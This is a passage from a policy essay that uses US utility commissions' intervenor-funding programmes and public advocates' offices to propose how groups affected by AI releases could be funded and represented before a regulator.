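| Massachusetts | Groups for particular residential customers or for low-income or overburdened communities; public bodies and Tribes; associations of three or more people whom the case may specifically and substantially affect | Cannot take part without a grant or, for an informal association, members' resources are small beside the cost | Yes, a perspective that other parties do not adequately represent |
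| Colorado, before its 2026 reform | Intervenors, except direct competitors of the utility | None in the section on payment | Yes, issues that the state's consumer advocate had not substantially addressed |

The California Legislature's *Intervenor's Fees And Expenses* (2010) is meant to encourage participation by all groups with a stake in utility regulation, but it limits payment to "customers" and their representatives. The California Public Utilities Commission requires a group to produce the articles or bylaws that authorise it to represent residential ratepayers. Because a group writes its own bylaws, they show only whom it intends to represent. Environmental groups can qualify by representing "residential customers with concerns for the environment", according to Legal Pathways to Deep Decarbonization's *California PUC's Intervenor Compensation Program*. Under a similar rule for AI,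 illustrators whose pictures were used to train a model might have to apply as chatbot subscribers rather than as people whose work was used.

California's hardship test for groups addresses the collective-action problem by comparing the cost of a case with what each household would gain from it. A group passes if a case costs $150,000 and would save each household $5 a year, however much money the group has. The Minnesota Legislature's *Compensation for Participants in Proceedings* (2025) bases eligibility on the organisation's size instead, so a large environmental charity could qualify in California but not in Minnesota.

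Neither test suits AI very well. California's test compares the cost of a case with an "economic interest", but a person with a small chance of being killed has a large interest that has no obvious price. Minnesota's staff limit would exclude some of the organisations best able to employ people who understand model testing. Illinois's hardship test similarly kept out experienced groups, and the state has since replaced "significant financial hardship" with "significant financial cost".

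A law can also make a group eligible for funding but not cover the cases in which that group takes part. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Report to the Legislature on Operation of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026) records payments to four non-profits under the state's 2023 law, two of which had never received any under the old law. The 2023 law also made Tribal governments eligible, but none has applied. Tribes had mostly taken part in cases about permits for energy infrastructure, which the law does not cover, and most Tribal communities buy power from co-operatives, which the commission cannot order to pay. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it made people living near data centres eligible but funded only cases about releasing models.

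Massachusetts has the most useful idea for AI. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2026) put rules in place in February that let three affected people apply for a grant together without forming a company or charity. Under the department's *Intervenor Support Grant Program*, they supply their names and addresses, describe their shared purpose and show that they need the money. They do not have to be customers. Three people rejected by the same hiring model could meet a test like this, but three people worried about an engineered pandemic probably could not, because the case must affect applicants "specifically and substantially". They would have to find an organisation to speak for them. An individual applying alone cannot get a grant, and applicants cannot appeal the director's decision.

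### How different must an intervenor be?

Colorado's old rule shows what can go wrong when a state requires a distinct perspective. Colorado General Assembly's *Intervenors other than the office of the utility consumer advocate* allowed payment only for issues that concerned the general body of consumers and that the advocate's office, which was paid to represent those consumers, had not substantially addressed. Westbrook and colleagues heard of only one application, which failed.

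In 2026 the legislature replaced the section, which nobody had used because its standards were unclear, according to Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1326* (2026). The replacement text in Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1326 House Floor Amendment* (2026) still required a "unique substantial contribution", but an intervenor would no longer have to show that the advocate had ignored the issue. California has had a more generous rule since 1992. Under the California Legislature's *California § 1802.5* (1992), work that supplements another party's case can still earn full payment if it contributes substantially to the decision.

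The difference would matter a great deal in the security-model case. A public advocate would certainly address whether six months was long enough to repair vulnerable software. Under Colorado's old rule, a hospital patients' group with evidence that hospitals take eleven months to make the repairs could go unpaid because the advocate had already covered the issue. A better test is whether the group added evidence or an argument that the agency would otherwise have lacked. The agency would still have a reason to refuse payment for submissions that only repeat earlier ones.

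### Ways of choosing representatives

Most of these programmes let any group that meets the published criteria apply. Newcomers can get in without knowing anybody, and the regulator does not have to predict which groups will matter. Cohen and Suzor favour objective criteria over invitations for this reason. But open rules favour people who have already organised. A handful of consumer and environmental groups do most of the work in California's programme, even though it has no fixed list. Washington reserves at least a third of its funding for groups that represent priority communities, but those groups have not used all of the reserved money.

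Someone must also interpret the criteria. In Wisconsin the commissioners do this, and advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that environmental groups had counted as representing the public interest under some commissioners but not others, depending on their politics. Industry-backed groups may also apply, which is one reason the Colorado General Assembly's *Financial disclosures by intervenors* requires intervenors to disclose any funding from the utility.

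A closed list of approved groups is faster, which makes it a reasonable choice for emergencies, but it is a poor choice for most other decisions. In Britain, ministers designate consumer bodies, such as Citizens Advice and Which?, that may send the competition authority a "super-complaint", and the authority must respond within ninety days. Groups on such a list could hire specialists and obtain security clearance in advance, which would help in an emergency case that lasted only a few weeks. But the list reflects the problems that the people who drew it up expected. If a model turned out to give pregnant women bad medical advice, the list might not include a midwives' organisation.

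An independent board can choose among applicants case by case. The governor appoints the five members of Michigan's board from lists supplied by the state's consumers' council and its attorney general. Members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to organisations seeking grants, and they meet in public. In 2024 the board funded five organisations, which took part in fifteen cases. A board can notice that nobody has applied on behalf of tenants, for example, and look for someone who will, though it may overlook other groups.

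Indiana's intervenor fund shows how gaps in representation can become permanent. Five parties to a 1990s legal settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant each received a seat on the committee that runs the fund. The original parties or departing members choose replacements, and two of the five current members have served since 1997. This arrangement has protected the fund from political interference, and people who have used the fund praise its independence. But the public cannot see who receives money, and people whose problems arose after the settlement have no seat on the committee.

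Giving each constituency seats on an AI board would also require deciding how many each should have. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, recall that the French Estates-General of 1789 gave one vote each to the clergy, the nobility and the commoners, although the commoners made up at least 97 per cent of the population. A board with one seat each for users, workers, authors and neighbours would likewise give equal votes to groups of different sizes.

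Elections give representatives a mandate and let voters replace them. In a Citizens Utility Board, a type of consumer organisation that Illinois created by statute in 1983, customers become members by making a contribution. The members elect the directors and can replace them if they argue for something the members dislike.

An AI version would first need an electorate. The obvious one is the company's list of account holders, but that would exclude affected people who have no account, such as a job applicant rejected with the help of the company's AI. The company would also control access to the list. California once tried to make utilities include consumer groups' appeals in their billing envelopes, but in *PG&E v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986) the Supreme Court held that this infringed the company's freedom of speech. An AI company could raise the same objection if it were required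 to show a notice in its app.

Turnout would be another problem. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, notes that Facebook's experiment with letting users vote on its policies failed because of low turnout. In the last vote, in 2012, about 670,000 of its roughly one billion users took part. Facebook had said the result would be binding only if 30 per cent voted.

### Choosing citizens by lot

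Random selection does not depend on turnout. Frazier proposes a council of 100 people, drawn at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions, which are documents that set out how a model should behave, and a company would have to train its models on one of them to win federal contracts. Companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions.

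This is only a proposal, but citizens' panels on AI already exist. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, names examples in Snohomish and Utah. Rose, who helped run public consultations at Meta and now works at IBM, wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to apply them. He also cites Taiwan, whose former digital minister says public trust rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after reforms that included new digital tools for participation. In that period Taiwan also had a change of government and handled the first year of the pandemic well, so it is hard to say how much the tools contributed.

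A panel's great advantage is that it includes people who would never join a campaign and who have no organisation to protect or career in AI policy. But a small panel can easily miss a small group. If a group makes up a fraction *q* of the population, the chance that a simple random sample of 100 people includes none of its members is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is about 37 per cent for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and about 90 per cent for one that makes up one in a thousand. Organisers can reserve places by age, region or income, but only for characteristics they have thought of. Cohen and Suzor add that panel members often lack both the mandate and the knowledge to speak for people who are absent.

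Whoever sets the panel's questions and writes its briefing also has considerable power. Frazier would have experts in government and industry compile the training material. In the security-model case, a panel could sensibly discuss how much risk to patients would justify an earlier release. But it would struggle to discover that the company's estimate of that risk left out hospitals with old equipment, because it would have no expert of its own and no right to question the company's. The panel's answer on values depends on that fact, so Rose's division of labour works only if somebody else has challenged the experts first.

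A panel also can't appeal a decision or return for the next case unless the law keeps it in existence. It is better suited to providing evidence of what informed citizens would accept. An agency could commission a panel and put its findings on the record, where intervenors could dispute them and the briefing the panel received.

### Whom does a self-appointed group represent?

Critics of funding intervenors will object that nobody elected them. A few lawyers with a grant can claim to speak for the public, which has no way to dismiss them. This objection is stronger in AI than in utility regulation, where the public's shared interest in low bills limits what the lawyers can claim on its behalf. In AI, one group may claim that the public wants development to stop, while another claims that it wants cheaper tutors for its children.

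A common defence of letting groups represent the public is that the people affected cannot speak for themselves. In Energy News Network's *New Minnesota law aims to lower barrier for participating in public utility* (2023), former state senator Patricia Torres Ray says that small non-profits speak for people who are usually not at hearings "because they cannot afford to be". This is a good reason to fund someone to represent them, but it doesn't show that the group that turns up understands what they want, and their absence makes that harder to check.

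A better reply, from Cohen and Suzor, is that people disagree about what the public interest is and change their views as new uses of AI appear, so no process can discover it once and for all. Panels and consultations that aim at consensus may hide the disagreement or leave out the people who would have objected. Organised groups therefore need ways to challenge decisions alongside the deliberation. On this view, an intervenor needs only to raise a neglected interest with someone who must respond, not to speak for the whole public.

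They also point out that excluding organised groups doesn't get rid of them. They cite a study of two online participation schemes, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, which found that networks of citizens had learned to exploit the rules. An intervenor, by contrast, has to give its name, and other parties can ask who pays it.

This reply succeeds where the group's contribution is evidence or argument. If an intervenor shows that a company's safety test missed a known weakness, the agency can check the test, and the number of people who voted for the intervenor makes no difference. Minnesota offers a modest example. Community Power and Minnesota Interfaith Power & Light, the two groups paid for the first time, were the first participants in an Xcel Energy rate case to raise what they called energy justice. The commission found their ideas helpful in setting rates and adopted several of their recommendations.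 (Since it may pay only groups that it has found helpful, its report could hardly contain examples of the other kind.)

Intervenors also couldn't get a mandate from the people exposed to accidents or misuse. The future victims of an attack can't elect a representative, because they don't know they will be victims. If only elected representatives could intervene, nobody would be allowed to speak about the gravest risks.

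The reply is weaker when a group makes claims about what people think. "Patients would accept a six-month delay" is a factual claim, and the agency should want evidence from a survey, a citizens' panel or patients themselves before believing it. The reply also doesn't help people who have no group to represent them. Disagreement among five well-organised intervenors can look like a complete debate even when the people with the most at stake are missing.

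It fails altogether when a group can bind other people. Cohen and Suzor suggest that lawmakers might let public interest groups negotiate ground rules directly with companies, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted such groups to take part when a regulator bargains with a firm. A group that negotiates can trade away things it could only argue about as an advocate. In the security-model case, a patients' group might drop its objection in return for early access for twenty hospitals, which would be a good bargain for patients at those hospitals. The group should be free to sign, but signing should end only its own right to appeal, so that patients at other hospitals can still contest the release.

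## Paying intervenors

The hospital patients' group in the security-model case may have the right to testify but only $20,000 in the bank. An expert who can repeat the company's tests will probably cost more than that and will expect payment during the case. If the law promises to reimburse the group two years later, the group will need a loan in the meantime, and the lender will want to know whether the group will still be reimbursed if the agency finds the testimony unhelpful.

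Utility regulators have dealt with this problem for more than forty years. Their programmes differ on who pays, how much, when, who decides and what the group must prove. A poor choice on any of these can leave a fund's money unclaimed.

### How commissions came to pay their critics

In the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), Congress encouraged state commissions to compensate intervenors who contributed to cases about certain federal energy goals. The act also let those intervenors seek their lawyers' fees in court if a state failed to comply. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted rules in 1980 to take advantage of the act. As Westbrook and colleagues recount, the state's supreme court had recently confirmed the commission's own limited power to award such fees, and by 1983 the commission was paying in a broader range of cases. Utilities challenged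 its authority, but a 1984 statute settled most of the dispute.

Some other states responded to PURPA but paid nobody. Alaska's commission set up a procedure in 1980, received three requests over the next thirty years and refused them all. NARUC's *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (December 2021), a survey for the national association of utility commissioners, found that sixteen states had legal authority to pay intervenors but only six had active programmes. By July 2026 thirteen states had active programmes and seven more had the authority without a programme. Some of the newer programmes have few results to judge. By May 2026, for example, Maine's had received one request and Connecticut's five.

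### A California claim, from notice to award

California's programme is the largest in the country, and it requires a lot of work from groups seeking payment, as one claim shows. In March 2018 the CPUC opened a case on protecting utility customers after disasters. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group that appears before the commission constantly, wanted to take part and recover its costs.

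Public Utilities Code section 1804 gives a group 30 days from the first procedural conference to file a notice of intent. The notice must describe the group's planned work and give an itemised estimate of what it will claim. The judge may then warn the group that its work is likely to duplicate someone else's or that its hopes for payment are unrealistic, but a favourable ruling does not guarantee payment. TURN filed on the thirtieth day. It did not have to prove financial hardship again, because a judge had found hardship a few months earlier, and that finding creates a presumption of hardship in cases begun within a year.

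The case stayed open for seven years. Under the CPUC's rules, a group may file a claim within 60 days of either the order that resolves its issue or the order that closes the case. TURN filed its last claim in October 2025, on the 59th day. It asked for $53,355 to cover about 117 hours of work, beginning with comments it wrote in September 2021, and the time spent preparing the claim.

To be paid at all, TURN had to show that it had made a substantial contribution. California's statute defines this as help that led the commission to adopt, at least in part, a group's factual or legal argument or its recommendation on policy or procedure. Some of TURN's successes were easy to trace. When the commission extended a ban on disconnecting telephone customers during the pandemic, the wireless industry's association wanted 30 days' notice of any further extension. TURN proposed two weeks, and the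 commission agreed. In 2024 TURN also protested the emergency plans of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, and the commission's staff rejected all three, partly for defects that TURN had pointed out.

A group can lose its main request and still be paid. TURN asked the commission to keep the case open and write permanent disaster protections for people on LifeLine, a subsidised telephone service. The commission refused, but it admitted it had wrongly called the issue outside the scope of the case, and it paid TURN for its work on that issue.

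CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN $38,622.50, or 72 per cent of its claim. The commission accepted hourly rates from $275, for a lawyer admitted in 2022, to $880, for one admitted in 1986 (TURN had asked for $885). It paid half the usual rates for time spent preparing the claim. Nearly all of the reduction was for 33.5 hours TURN spent on two issues the commission decided not to address. The commission has since opened another case that may address both issues, and TURN can claim those hours again in that case if they prove useful.

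The statute gave the commission 75 days to decide the claim, but the commission took 154, and TURN waited about four and a half years in all for a decision on its 2021 work. TURN could prove its claim because it had sorted every hour into one of fifteen codes as it worked. The patients' group, in its first case, would probably not know to keep such records.

Several other states have made quite different choices.

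| Programme | Who pays | When the group receives money | Who decides | What the group must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Usually the utility in the case | After the decision | The commission, after a judge's review | A contribution to an order or decision, and financial hardship |
| Michigan | Energy utilities, through an annual levy | Up to 85 per cent as costs arise, the rest after a final report | An independent board | A plan and budget, then an acceptable report |
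| Illinois, since June 2026 | Utilities, through a fund | After the case, with interim payments in limited circumstances | The commission, on an outside administrator's advice | Significant cost, and participation that was not immaterial |
| Indiana | A trust created by a legal settlement | Within about 30 days of submitting receipts | A five-member committee | Lack of means, and an interest the state advocate does not represent |

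### Who pays

The simplest way to pay intervenors is to charge the company in the case. In California, the utility pays the award and recovers it from customers within a year. But payment then depends on one company staying solvent. A neighbourhood association in Sacramento won an award in a case about a gas storage project, but received only a fraction of it after the developer went bankrupt. The legislature had to amend the California Public Utilities Code to let the commission make up the difference, and the amendment covered only that award. A group that contests a young AI company's application would run the same risk.

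A common fund lets companies share the risk of having to pay for interventions. Michigan's larger utilities share most of the cost of the state's grants in proportion to their revenue from residential customers, whether or not a group opposes them that year. New York has a narrower programme for disputes over where to build power plants and transmission lines. Developers pay a fee when they apply, based on the plant's capacity or the line's length, and the money helps local governments take part. An AI agency could charge a similar fee for release applications, but only a levy like Michigan's would also pay for work on rules, when there is no applicant to charge.

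Without a regulated rate, an AI company's customers and shareholders would share the cost of a levy in proportions that are hard to predict. The levy need not be large. Michigan's grant budget of $2.1 million a year equals about 0.04 per cent of $5 billion, the revenue at which the FRONTIER Act would start requiring a company to hire an assessor.

Oregon and Washington ask utilities and consumer groups to negotiate funding agreements, which the state's commission then approves. Washington's early guidance limited the cost to 0.1 per cent of a utility's operating revenue, up to $300,000 a year. Participants like the predictability. However, groups must negotiate their income with the company they intend to oppose, and a new AI group with no record of success would be in a weak position.

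Indiana's trust currently charges nobody. It began with $3 million from the settlement over the abandoned nuclear plant, and Duke Energy added $2.5 million in later settlements. The trust spends only its investment income. At a 5 per cent return, $5.5 million would produce $275,000 a year, which might not cover one large case, and users of the fund say it can run out before the year ends. A state attorney general who settled with an AI company might be able to create a similar trust without new legislation. But the money would arrive only after something had gone wrong, and nobody could rely on getting more.

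An AI company might argue that a levy forces it to subsidise speech hostile to it. In *PG&E v. Public Utilities Commission*, the billing-envelope case, the Supreme Court objected to making a company help spread a message it opposed, but California has continued to charge companies for intervenors' costs. The nearest helpful precedent is *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), in which the Supreme Court let a public university charge students a fee that supported groups some of them disliked, provided that the university distributed the money without regard to the groups' viewpoints. If courts applied the same reasoning to an AI fund, the fund would be easier to defend in court if groups that wanted a model released were as eligible for money as groups that wanted it stopped.

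### How much, and to whom

California and Maine set no limit on awards. Connecticut allows up to $1.2 million a year in total, $300,000 per case and $100,000 per participant in a case. Minnesota allows each participant up to $50,000 per case and $200,000 per year. Idaho allows $40,000 per case, shared among all intervenors. At $500 an hour, a rate within the range that TURN received, Idaho's limit would pay for 80 hours of expert work. That could be enough to criticise a company's safety report, but probably not to repeat the company's tests.

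Klass, Welton and colleagues (2022), in *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's New Office of Public Participation*, argue against any cap on costs, because the groups with the least money cannot make up the difference. They are right about low caps like Idaho's. But a legislature is more likely to create a fund if it knows the maximum cost. Without a limit for each group, two or three experienced organisations could also take most of the money. A cap for each case that rises with the difficulty of the evidence seems better than no cap.

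A programme can also spend generously without reaching the people it was meant for. The Ontario Energy Board, which regulates the province's electricity and gas, pays intervenors from charges on utilities. According to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), the board awarded C$5.25 million in the year to March 2015. Six associations of manufacturers, landlords, power producers and large energy users received about C$2.1 million, or 40 per cent. Of the ten largest recipients, the two that most clearly represented households, the Vulnerable Energy Consumers Coalition and the Consumers Council of Canada, received about C$1 million between them.

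Hydro One, a large Ontario utility, wanted intervenors to file surveys, policy statements or minutes of meetings to prove that they were taking direction from the people they claimed to represent. The request was reasonable, although Hydro One had an obvious interest in facing fewer opponents. Based on the figures, an AI fund may also need a safeguard against businesses taking too much of its money. Software firms that build products on a frontier model have a stake in its release and can usually afford a lawyer. If the fund's rules were as open as Ontario's, these firms could take a large share of the money intended for patients or job applicants.

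### When the money arrives

One organisation that often appears before the CPUC told Westbrook and colleagues that payment comes, on average, about 30 months after a case opens, so it expects to wait that long before a new lawyer's first case brings in any money. Groups without reserves borrow at 9 or 10 per cent.

Simple interest is the sum borrowed, times the yearly rate, times the number of years. If a group borrows $300,000 at 10 per cent, spends it at the start of a case and receives its award 30 months later, the interest is

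$300,000 × 0.10 × 2.5 = $75,000.

So even a group that recovers all its costs ends up $75,000 poorer. In practice, it would spend the money gradually. If it spread the spending evenly over the first eighteen months, it would borrow for 21 months on average and owe $52,500 in interest. It would lose about $83,000 more if the commission cut its claim in the same proportion as TURN's. Few small charities could survive such losses, even if they won their claims. One intervenor brought its banker to meet a commissioner so that the banker could see the problem firsthand.

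The CPUC also makes groups wait longer by deciding claims late. In 2013 California's state auditor reported that the commission had met its 75-day deadline for only 6 per cent of the claims it decided between 2008 and 2012. The commission faces no penalty for delay, and it pays interest on overdue awards at a fraction of the rate that groups pay their lenders. Faster decisions would help, but groups would still receive nothing until the case was over.

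More than half of the active state programmes now commit money earlier. People usually call these upfront grants, though a group seldom receives the whole sum in advance. In Michigan, the board approves a budget, pays up to 85 per cent of it as the group sends in receipts, and holds back the last 15 per cent until it has accepted a final report. If a group spent the same $300,000 at the start, recovered 85 per cent after one month and waited 30 months for the rest, it would owe about $13,400 in interest instead of $75,000.

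A promise made at the start also helps intervenors plan. Those interviewed for NARUC wanted to know the amount in advance so that they could hire the right experts and set a budget. Under California's system, a group must guess what a judge will think of its work years later, so it may reasonably hire a cheaper expert or none.

Maine used to calculate payment at the end of a case, and no one applied. The state then moved payment to the beginning and let groups apply at any point, with no fixed cap, but only one group had asked for money by May 2026. The commission expects more applications when larger construction cases begin, but it also thinks that too few people know about the programme.

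### Who decides

In California, the agency that a group has spent years criticising also decides whether to pay it. An administrative law judge reviews the record, sometimes without having heard the case, and judges differ in how they apply the tests. One frequent intervenor requested the same hourly rate for the same outside lawyer in three cases and received three different rates. Another kept conservative time records, had its hours cut anyway, and admitted it was tempted to inflate its hours next time.

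Some of the people Westbrook and colleagues interviewed suggested that commissions should use the final decision to rule on each group's contribution, while the evidence is fresh. This would shorten the wait and should improve the judgments, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

Illinois puts an outside administrator between the group and the commission. The administrator helps applicants prepare their claims, checks them and normally makes a recommendation within 30 days. The commission then has 60 days to decide unless it opens an investigation. If it does nothing, the recommendation takes effect. California's deadline has no such consequence, which may explain why the CPUC missed it so often.

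Michigan goes further and leaves the whole decision to its independent board. The board's members must know about consumer advocacy and must judge plans before anyone knows which arguments will succeed. The board regularly spends its full $2.1 million, and it estimates in its annual reports that customers save far more than the grants cost. Indiana's equally independent committee usually pays quickly, but it often reduces grants without giving a reason, and one lawyer with 25 years in private practice described applying to it as a last resort. Applicants benefit much less from a committee's independence from the regulator if they cannot find out how it decides.

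### What a group must show

Illinois has tested how high the standard for payment can go before groups stop applying. Its 2021 law paid intervenors only if the commission adopted a material recommendation they had made on a significant issue. This gave groups a financial reason to make only arguments the commission was likely to accept. If a study costs $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of persuading the commission, the expected payment is $10,000, however important the study would be if it were right. Commissioners deciding whether to adopt a recommendation were also deciding, in effect, whether the group that made it would be paid. The rule was hard to apply to cases that settled.

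In 2025 Illinois granted seven requests, worth $468,730 in total. Its fund was collecting more than $1.5 million a year from utilities and held more than $6 million at the end of December. The strict standard was probably not the only reason so little was paid out, because the hardship test excluded experienced groups and many community organisations had never heard of the fund. Since June 2026 a group has qualified unless the commission finds its participation "immaterial". It is too early to know how many more groups will apply.

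The lower standard suits AI better. Suppose an expert warns that a model could help someone attack a hospital, and the agency investigates and decides that the company's safeguards are adequate. The agency has rejected the expert's recommendation but still learned something it needed to know. Paying only the winning side would discourage other experts from raising serious but uncertain dangers.

### When the company withdraws

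An AI company could end a release case at any time by withdrawing the model. Under a rule like California's, the intervenors' payment would then depend on what the agency had already decided.

AT&T fought over this point for years. In 2011 it proposed to buy a competitor, T-Mobile USA, and the CPUC opened an investigation so that it could advise the federal regulators. AT&T claimed that the commission had no jurisdiction. TURN argued that it did, and the investigation went ahead. TURN also won a series of disputes over access to documents, which let all the parties study thousands of pages of confidential data, including a financial model of the merger. TURN's economist filed a detailed opinion on the effects in California. AT&T then abandoned the purchase for reasons unrelated to the case. The commission dismissed the investigation in 2012, affirmed all its earlier rulings and awarded TURN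 $255,944. The Center for Accessible Technology, a disability group with a smaller role, received $20,286.

AT&T objected that nobody could have contributed to a decision the commission never made. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2016), a case named after an AT&T subsidiary. It held that a group could earn payment by contributing to a procedural or interim ruling, as long as that ruling became part of the final order. But the court found the commission's reasoning too broad, so it cancelled the two awards and told the commission to reconsider them.

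The commission awarded the same amounts again, reasoning that the groups' work would have influenced a decision on the merger if there had been one. In a second *New Cingular* ruling (2018), the court cancelled the awards again. It told the commission to tie the money to decisions it had actually made and, if the time records were too imprecise for this, to reduce the claims accordingly. The judges acknowledged that groups might find it unfair to go unpaid for good work, but said that only the legislature could change the statute.

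Other groups in the same case had very different results. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Greenlining Institute* awarded 93 per cent of a claim for $165,634. The CPUC gave a coalition that included the National Asian American Coalition less than 18 per cent of its claim for $242,243. A lender would have had little idea in advance what either claim was worth.

If applied to AI, the *New Cingular* rule could deny repayment for the most effective work. Suppose a group spends $40,000 to win access to a model's test logs and $200,000 on experts to analyse them. The experts find a serious fault, and the company withdraws the model a week before the decision. The group can recover the $40,000 because that work led to a ruling. It cannot recover the $200,000, even though the experts' analysis may be why the company withdrew the model. A company that understood the rule could also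 withdraw, reapply a few months later and leave its opponents to pay for the first round.

A legislature could prevent this with a short clause making reasonable work payable up to the date of withdrawal, whatever the reason for withdrawing. If the company later reapplied, the agency could let the group use its earlier work in the new case, much as the CPUC allowed TURN to carry its unpaid hours forward. Grants on Michigan's model would reduce the problem further, because the group would already have most of its money.

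### Why a federal agency needs explicit authority

Federal agencies began paying intervenors at about the same time as the states, with less success. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pay for participants' lawyers and experts in its rulemakings. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, and they had to be unable to afford the cost themselves. The FTC could spend up to $1 million a year.

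Much of the money went to consumer groups that broadly supported the rules the FTC's staff had proposed. Businesses complained that the agency was paying its allies to agree with it. The complaint reached Congress when the FTC was already in trouble for trying to restrict television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress limited what each group could receive and set money aside for small businesses. The programme soon fell into disuse, and Congress repealed the authority in 1994. An AI fund would be open to the same attack if the agency's staff chose the recipients, which is another reason to have an independent board choose them.

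Courts have ruled against payments to intervenors by agencies that lack a statute like the FTC's. In New York, the Greene County Planning Board opposed a power line and asked the Federal Power Commission to cover its costs. In 1977 the full federal appeals court for the region held that the commission could not pay without authority from Congress. Another appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1981) and stopped a Food and Drug Administration programme that paid participants. A new AI office in the Commerce Department should therefore not assume that a general power to hold hearings includes the power to pay intervenors.

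Even an agency with explicit authority to pay intervenors may not use it. PURPA gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the Federal Power Commission, the power to pay the reasonable costs of people who take part in its cases. It also authorised an Office of Public Participation to run the programme. According to Klass and colleagues, the authorisation went unused for more than forty years, until Congress directed FERC to set up the office in a 2020 spending law. FERC launched it in 2021 and planned a rulemaking on payments.

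There is no sign that FERC has paid an intervenor since then. FERC's *About the Office of Public Participation* describes the office's role as education, outreach and support, and *A Letter from the Directors* (2026) reports technical and procedural help. This is useful to people who do not know how to file a document, but it does not pay for an expert. Congress allowed FERC to pay intervenors but set no deadline and created no dedicated fund. An AI statute would need to say that the agency "shall" pay eligible groups and name the source of the money.

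### Terms for groups with little cash

Michigan's design is the best starting point for groups like the patients' group, because a levy supplies the money and an independent board commits it before the work begins. The group would still need cash for its first invoices. Massachusetts lets its programme's director advance up to 20 per cent of a grant to a group in significant hardship, or up to $60,000 on a $300,000 grant. That should be enough to retain an expert and let the group pay later bills as the instalments arrive.

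The board would also have to decide quickly. Wisconsin sometimes makes its awards months into a case, when it may be too late to hire anyone. Indiana's trust refuses to cover anything a group spent before its grant was approved, so advocates there have hired experts at their own risk. An AI agency might rule on a model faster than some states decide on a grant. For emergency orders, the board could copy Oregon, where groups that represent low-income or environmental justice communities can qualify in advance for annual funding and receive some of it upfront.

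Paying intervenors early can waste public money. California's method protects the public from paying for useless testimony, and the state auditor who criticised the CPUC's delays also found that it examined claims rigorously. A board that judges plans will sometimes fund a group that turns out to have little to say, but it can limit its losses by paying in instalments, stopping if the work is poor and withholding the final 15 per cent until it has seen a report. Under California's method the group bears nearly all of the risk, and the groups that can bear it are mostly those that have done so before. Those experienced groups could continue to claim their costs afterwards, which would leave more of the grant money for newcomers such as the patients' group.

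## Setting up a permanent public advocate

A grant helps the patients' group fight a case it already knows about. Between cases the group has no money to read what companies file, so it may not notice that a company has stopped running a safety test. When the next case begins, its experts need weeks to catch up on the filings.

A public advocate's staff read the filings all year. Duncan, Eagles and Suetake (2026), in *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, count forty-four states with at least one such advocate. Most advocates have a statutory right to join any case before their commission, according to *Public Advocate* (2025), a guide from the energy research group RMI. They do not have to prove hardship, and their salaries do not depend on whether a judge finds their work useful. Outsiders would have at most forty days to prepare under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders,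 and a staffed office with a right to join could start reading on the first day.

A permanent office can also influence a company before a case begins. In North Carolina, utilities and other groups ask the advocate's staff how a proposal is likely to be received. Dan Clodfelter, a former commissioner there, told Duncan and colleagues that the staff get such questions hourly and that he had known nothing about this work before he took the job. A group that exists only for the length of a grant can't offer this kind of advice.

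### The powers, clause by clause

California's Public Advocates Office has 183 authorised positions, about ten times the national average for such offices. Section 309.5 of the state's Public Utilities Code sets its goal as obtaining the lowest possible rates consistent with reliable and safe service. In disputes over how to divide costs among customers, the office must mainly consider households and small businesses.

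The section also requires enough staff to represent customers effectively in "all significant proceedings". The office can compel any company the commission regulates to produce whatever information the office considers necessary, and the clause does not limit this power to pending cases. If the company objects, a commissioner decides in writing. Before accusing a company of misconduct in a complaint, the office must meet with the company informally and try in good faith to reach agreement.

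The Public Advocates Office's *2025 Annual Report* gives an authorised budget of $54.9 million for 2025–26. In 2025 the office took part in 160 cases and filed 756 documents. In many of the cases, no other party represented only customers. In one case, Southern California Edison asked for an increase of $1.9 billion and the commission allowed $819 million. The office, which is not a neutral judge of its own influence, credits its analysis for the reduction.

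Maine has a comparable law for a much smaller state. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 35-A, Chapter 17. Public Advocate*, the advocate can join cases, appeal like any other party, hire expert witnesses and use its own lawyers. Neither the advocate nor the staff may own shares in a utility that operates in the state. (A similar rule for AI would exclude many former employees of AI companies until they sold their shares.)

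Maine's advocate can also petition the commission to open a case about a company's rates or service. For AI, this power may be more valuable than the right to intervene, because there is no case to join if companies don't need permission to release a model. The law would have to require officials to give a reasoned answer to each petition, or they could ignore inconvenient ones.

Utilities in Maine must send the advocate a copy of everything they file with the commission, but other data can be hard to get. In the Maine Public Utilities Commission's *Request for Access to Competitive Electricity Provider Data* (2024), the commissioners refused to authorise two utilities to give the advocate data about the companies that sell electricity to households. The legislature rewrote the law the next year. Under *§ 1708. Information from utilities, standard-offer service providers and competitive electricity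 providers* (FindLaw), the commission can now also order those sellers to produce data if the advocate shows good cause.

The commission still decides what counts as good cause, much as a commissioner in California rules on companies' objections. Officials at an AI agency might side with a company because they need its cooperation on something else. A statute could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the ruling and letting the advocate appeal it.

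### Where to put the office

Duncan and colleagues count thirty advocates' offices that are separate state agencies, thirteen that belong to an attorney general's office, eleven that are non-profits and two that answer to the legislature. The offices have a median budget of $2 million and a median staff of eight. Tomich (2025), in *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*, reported the size of three offices that now face a rush of cases about data centres. Their sizes are shown here beside that of California's office.

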